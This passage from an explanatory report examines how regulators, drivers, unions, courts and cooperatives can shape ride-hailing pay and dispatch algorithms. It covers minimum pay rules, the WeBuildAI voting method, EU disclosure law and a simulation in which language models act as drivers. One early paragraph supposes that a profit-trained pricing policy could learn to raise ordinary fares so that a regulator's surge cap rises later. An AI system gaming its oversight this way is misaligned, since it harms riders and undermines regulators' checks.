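A fixed pay floor is the easiest of these rules to enforce. A driver knows the length of her trip and what she received, and can check her pay against the minimum in the city's online calculator. Setting the floor is harder, because the regulator needs to know drivers' costs and utilization, and the companies hold much of that information. Months after the lockouts began, the New York City Comptroller had to ask the TLC for data on them in the *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024). Companies must now report each available car's position and status at least once a minute, and give a reason whenever they keep a driver offline. Regulators also make mistakes. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *TLC Proposed Further Amendment of Rules re Minimum Pay* (2025), issued a month after the TLC adopted the 2025 rules, proposes a correction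 to the rate for trips that leave the city.

To enforce a surge cap, a regulator needs the price of every quote, including those that riders refuse, and a normal fare to compare them with. Kügler and colleagues based the normal fare on old taxi records, which their operator could not change. If a regulator used a platform's own recent fares instead, a policy trained to maximize profit could learn to raise ordinary fares now so that the cap would be higher later.

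The regulator can instead set fares itself, as New York does for yellow taxis, but then it has to keep them up to date. Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*, reports that the TLC has raised them only once in 14 years, in 2022, and that drivers' costs have risen about 16% since then. App drivers' minimum pay, by contrast, usually rises with inflation every March.

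Adaptive penalties need the most data. The simulated regulator knew how many people wanted to travel from each region, including those who never considered a car. A real regulator would have to estimate this, and platform data cover only the people who open the app. The regulator would also need the figures quickly, although even penalties reset only every three hours scored better than the fixed penalty used for comparison.

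New York's old pay formula was a simple adaptive rule that used last year's utilization to set next year's pay. Uber and Lyft could raise measured utilization by logging drivers off, and a 2% cut in hours online could get them a year of lower driver pay. If the formula had adjusted pay gradually, without the 53% threshold, the companies would have gained less from the last fraction of a percentage point of utilization. They would still have gained from locking drivers out unless the regulator also counted the time drivers spent waiting to get back in.

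## Giving drivers and riders a say in what the system optimizes

A welfare function needs weights for drivers, riders and the platform, and a pay floor needs a level. Usually an engineer or a regulator picks these numbers. The drivers and riders affected could have a say by stating their preferences, learning how the system works and responding to it, bargaining or suing as a group, or running the platform themselves.

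### Turning preferences into votes

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe an allocation system built from the preferences of the people it affects. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organizations that feed people. The charity has to choose which organization gets each donation, and a needier organization may be farther away.

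Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation. From each person's choices, a program estimated a scoring formula:

$s_i(x) = \sum_k \beta_{ik}\,x_k$

Here $x_k$ is the value of feature $k$ for a possible recipient, and $\beta_{ik}$ is the weight that person $i$'s choices imply for that feature. Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves, then keep whichever version they thought represented them better.

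The same kind of question could show what a minute is worth to a driver. Suppose she prefers a £12 trip with a five-minute pickup to a £15 trip with a 15-minute pickup. Her pickup time is then worth more than 30p a minute to her. If she would choose the £15 trip over the £12 one when its pickup is ten minutes, her time is worth less than 60p a minute. A few more answers would narrow the range enough to use in a reward.

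When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The program combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each recipient points for its place in each ranking. The charity's staff then choose from the highest-ranked options. The table applies the method to an imaginary ride request, with two points for first place and one for second.

| Candidate | Two riders' models, each | Two drivers' models, each | A third driver's model | Total |
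|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Driver who has waited longest | 1 | 1 | 2 | **6** |
| Driver who has earned least today | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The driver who has waited longest gets the trip, although only one model ranks her first. If the riders' models carried 60% of the voting weight instead of 40%, the trip would go to the nearest driver, so someone still has to choose the weights. When Lee and colleagues asked participants to divide the voting power between the groups, participants gave the largest share to the charity's staff. Drivers might give Uber's staff a smaller share.

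Participants felt that their models represented them, and the combined system distributed food more fairly than the staff's past decisions without becoming less efficient. But everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, whereas drivers want higher fares, riders want lower ones, and the platform wants a share. A driver whose time is worth 35p a minute would gain by answering as if it were worth £1, and she wouldn't lose a fare by doing so, as she would by refusing a real trip. The method is probably better suited to sharing trips among drivers than to setting their pay.

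Participants also judged one allocation at a time, but a dispatch policy affects where cars will be an hour later. People might reasonably vote in every case for the driver who has waited longest, and then dislike the long pickups that result.

### Letting drivers choose the question

In elicitation, researchers still decide which features people compare, whereas in co-design, participants help define the problem. In *Stakeholder-Centered AI Design* (2023), Zhang, Boltz and colleagues showed drivers interactive charts of their own trip records. The drivers used the charts to describe the trade-offs behind their working patterns, and pointed out influences on their well-being that were missing from the data.

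FairFare, the tool that measured take rates in Colorado, was also co-designed with drivers. Calacci and colleagues report that the drivers' union they worked with had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organizers thought legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. Drivers first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers, but that would have meant taking a screenshot of each offer within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. The group chose the take rate instead because it was measurable. The platforms' control of the data therefore limited what drivers could investigate, even in a project they helped direct.

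Organizers said that FairFare, a tool with data from only 45 drivers, influenced the wording and passage of a Colorado transparency law, Senate Bill 24-75. However, the evidence comes from interviews with the people who campaigned for the law. Uber's and Lyft's reward functions did not change.

### What the law requires platforms to disclose

The EU Platform Work Directive goes further than most transparency laws. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) summarizes its Article 9, which requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, the relative importance of those parameters, and how workers' own behavior affects the decisions. This includes decisions about pay and task pricing, but platforms don't have to disclose exact formulas.

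Kala could learn from a truthful disclosure whether refusing offers changes the pay a driver sees later, which her trip records could not show. She might still not learn what the system is designed to optimize. Two policies can use the same inputs, such as location, time and demand, even if one is trained to maximize profit and the other to maximize driver earnings. Drivers who want to influence the objective need the platform to disclose the reward as well as the inputs.

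*A window of opportunity at risk* explains that the directive also requires people to make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions, and gives worker and employer organizations a role. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert to examine the system, and the platform pays if it is large enough. This could help more than a plain-language notice, because an expert can ask what reward the system optimizes and test whether the answer is accurate.

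EU member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, published in August, Szabová (2026) called progress across the EU slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on January 1, 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, its drivers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

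A right to information also doesn't guarantee that drivers get it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to drivers. That October, a lower court found that Uber had not complied, as the drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Calacci and colleagues report that platforms' failure to comply with data requests also held back Worker Info Exchange, which collected the records for the Oxford audit. Even a driver who gets her own records needs other drivers' records to tell an unusual week from a pay cut.

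### A simulation of drivers who know the rules

Wang and Fielbaum simulated what might happen once drivers can read the rules. They placed 500 drivers in Manhattan for a day of requests based on taxi records from March 2016. A language model called Jev made each driver's decisions, with instructions to maximize that driver's net income. It could accept or refuse trips and paid offers to relocate, or move the driver elsewhere without pay.

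The platform used one of two relocation policies, neither of which involved RL. The reactive policy sent idle drivers to zones that had just lost requests. The anticipatory policy forecast demand and paid for a move only if the expected commission exceeded the move's cost. In half of the runs, the drivers received six paragraphs explaining the platform's rules at the level of detail that the directive requires. The table shows what changed when drivers received this explanation.

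| | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation offers accepted | From 22% to 75% | From 19% to 73% |
| Each driver's daily net income | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |
| Platform's daily profit | −$5,420 | +$330 |
| Share of requests served | −0.2 points | +0.3 points |

Disclosure changed drivers' behavior a great deal but lowered their income by less than 1%. Under the reactive policy, drivers had been turning down most relocation offers, then often moving to the same places without pay. Once they knew the rules, they accepted the offers, and the platform paid them about $3,400 more a day to relocate. But total fares fell by $6,600, because trips were slightly fewer and shorter and because having drivers already committed to a busy zone lowered its surge price. Drivers kept 70% of each fare, so they lost about $4,600 in fares, more than they gained in relocation payments.

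Each simulated driver had a good reason to accept, but when they all accepted, they helped lower the fares they depended on. The drivers could not discuss this or agree to hold out, so better information gave them no bargaining power.

The simulation is also relevant to drivers who lack the time or tools to study the rules. In another set of runs, only 100 drivers used the language model and the other 400 did whatever the platform asked. With the rules disclosed, the 100 each earned $7 a day more under the reactive policy than they would have in a fleet where everyone complied, while the others earned about $3 less. Under the anticipatory policy, the 100 gained $90 each and the others about $3, because the extra income came from requests that would otherwise have gone unserved.

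Wang and Fielbaum conclude that regulators need not choose between transparency and efficient operations. Their simulation supports this only for a platform with no embarrassing practices to disclose. The simulated platform based relocation payments on distance and shortages and charged everyone the same commission, so disclosure could not reveal personalized pay. It also kept its rules fixed after publishing them, whereas a real platform could change them in response.

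The uninformed drivers already saw fares, idle drivers, requests and expected demand for every zone, so the test probably understates what drivers on real apps would gain from disclosure. In the test, drivers could not log off, and passengers accepted every ride regardless of the fare. Wang and Fielbaum cite research on drivers who log off together to trigger surge pricing, which would be easier if drivers knew the rules.

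The largest difference from a real marketplace is that language models took the place of human drivers. Jev answered all 17 questions in a comprehension test correctly and, unlike a human driver, didn't get tired or have rent to pay. When drivers learned the reactive policy's rules, the platform's profit fell with Jev but rose in a smaller test with a second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, so even the effect on the platform could depend on the model. Tests with these agents can reveal weaknesses in a policy before a platform uses it, but they can't show what human drivers would do or which objective they would choose.

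### Bargaining as a group

Massachusetts voters approved a law in November 2024 that lets ride-hailing drivers form a union and negotiate over pay, benefits and working conditions without becoming employees. California passed a similar law in October 2025. A union could ask for a minimum share of each fare, payment for waiting, or a ban on using a driver's past refusals to set her pay. It could also ask to see the reward function before the platform trains a new policy.

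The details of such a contract matter because the platform can adjust whatever it leaves out. If a union wins only higher pay per trip, new drivers can join and cancel out the gain. Guaranteeing hourly earnings, with waiting time included, would prevent this, but the platform would then want fewer drivers online. The union's members might agree to a cap on drivers, since it would protect their own work.

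Occasional drivers would have little say in that decision. In Massachusetts, a union needs signatures from 25% of "active" drivers, defined as those who complete more rides than the median driver. About an eighth of all drivers could therefore choose a union for everyone. Only drivers who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter can then vote on any agreement, so somebody who gives seven rides a week cannot. People who depend on the work have a good claim to more influence, but flexible hours, which occasional drivers care about most, could easily be neglected.

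Neither law covers food couriers, and riders and merchants take no part in the talks. If a pay rise led the platform to raise fares, as in the earlier example, the union and the platform could both accept that without hearing from the riders who would be priced out.

### The Amsterdam action against Uber

Drivers can also ask a court to intervene. On September 2, 2026, Worker Info Exchange International, a foundation linked to the group behind the Oxford audit's data, filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the action covers drivers in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania.

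The foundation alleges that Uber's pay and dispatch systems breach Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, by making automated decisions that significantly affect drivers. It also alleges that Uber unlawfully used drivers' data to develop its AI systems and sent data outside the EU without proper safeguards. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026). No ruling was known as of December 2026.

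Oxera, an economics consultancy hired by the foundation, estimates that dynamic pay has cost affected British drivers £5,300 a year since 2021 and lowered their real hourly pay by £3.44. It estimates that affected Dutch drivers have lost €7,500 a year since 2022, or €7.15 an hour. The British hourly figure is close to the fall found in the Oxford audit, and as with the audit, how much of that fall the pay system caused will be in question in court. At £3.44 an hour, a loss of £5,300 implies about 1,540 hours of driving a year, or 30 hours a week, so the annual figure applies to people who drive a lot.

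A court could order compensation, which would make some pay practices more expensive in future. In Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the foundation also says it wants the court to make Uber pay drivers fairly and show how it calculates pay. A ruling on automated decisions alone might change little, since Uber could add human review and keep the same objective. The claim about training data could have a larger effect, because if Uber could not use drivers' past behavior to develop its systems, it would find it much harder to learn the lowest pay each driver will accept.

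Bringing such a case takes outside money, and here a litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, pays the costs. If Uber doesn't cover its fee, the funder can take up to 25% of a driver's compensation, or 22.5% from union members. The European Trade Union Confederation is cooperating with the foundation, according to ETUC's *Invitation* (2025). But drivers do not all want the same outcome. When a Dutch union argued that Uber drivers were employees, some drivers took Uber's side, and in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026).

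Drivers can challenge automated decisions under data protection law, but the process is slow. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions to suspend drivers' accounts. The decision did not concern pay. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that cooperated on the case, traces the case to a complaint filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

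### Platforms that drivers own

A driver cooperative can choose the reward its system optimizes without having to persuade a company to change it. The Drivers Cooperative, which began offering rides in New York in 2021, took a 15% commission and said its drivers earned 8% to 10% more per trip than on Uber or Lyft. A sister cooperative in Colorado, launched in 2024, promised drivers 80% of each fare. Those rates are better for drivers than most of the take rates in the trip records, but drivers need enough trips to benefit.

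The main obstacle for cooperatives is their small size. Pickup distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the density of free cars, so a cooperative with 4% as many free cars as a large platform would have to send them five times as far. Its riders wait longer, so fewer people use it and its drivers earn less per hour, even if they keep more of each fare. The New York cooperative came to rely heavily on contracts for medical and disability transport, where passengers book ahead and a small fleet is less of a disadvantage.

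RideAustin, a nonprofit that drivers did not own, grew quickly after Uber and Lyft left Austin in 2016 over a dispute about background checks. It lost much of its business when they returned a year later, and closed in 2020. Its history shows that a city can support a local app, but also that RideAustin depended heavily on the absence of larger rivals.

Driver ownership also gives drivers an incentive to exclude others. If the 1,000 drivers who earned £20 an hour in the earlier example owned the platform and limited it to 900 drivers, each would earn £22.22 an hour. The other 100 would lose the work, and riders would wait longer. If a cooperative trained its dispatcher to maximize members' hourly income and let it choose the fleet size, the dispatcher would learn to choose the smaller fleet. Giving riders seats on the board would help riders, but not people who had yet to join.

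### Asking people who aren't there

Riders who can't afford a trip are easy to miss because they leave no trip record. In the fare example, a survey sent after each ride would miss 55% of potential riders, who might accept a longer wait for a lower fare. Platforms know who opened the app and left without booking, so they could survey those people too, but they would still miss anyone who has stopped opening the app.

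Restaurants are easier to find and often have trade associations that could represent them. The Platform Work Directive protects people who do platform work, so it gives restaurants no say over couriers. A separate EU regulation requires platforms to explain how they rank businesses in search results, but that doesn't help a restaurant when a courier arrives 15 minutes after the food is ready.

People who never use the app have only their elected representatives to speak for them. Including them in a vote like WeBuildAI's would again raise the problem of how to weight the votes. Suppose a policy that adds cars to the road costs each of 100,000 residents 2p a day in delays and gives each of 1,000 drivers £5. The drivers would gain £5,000 in total and the residents would lose £2,000, but with one vote each the residents would win by 100 to 1. Counting money instead of votes would favor the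 drivers, but it would also give more influence to people whose time is worth more money.
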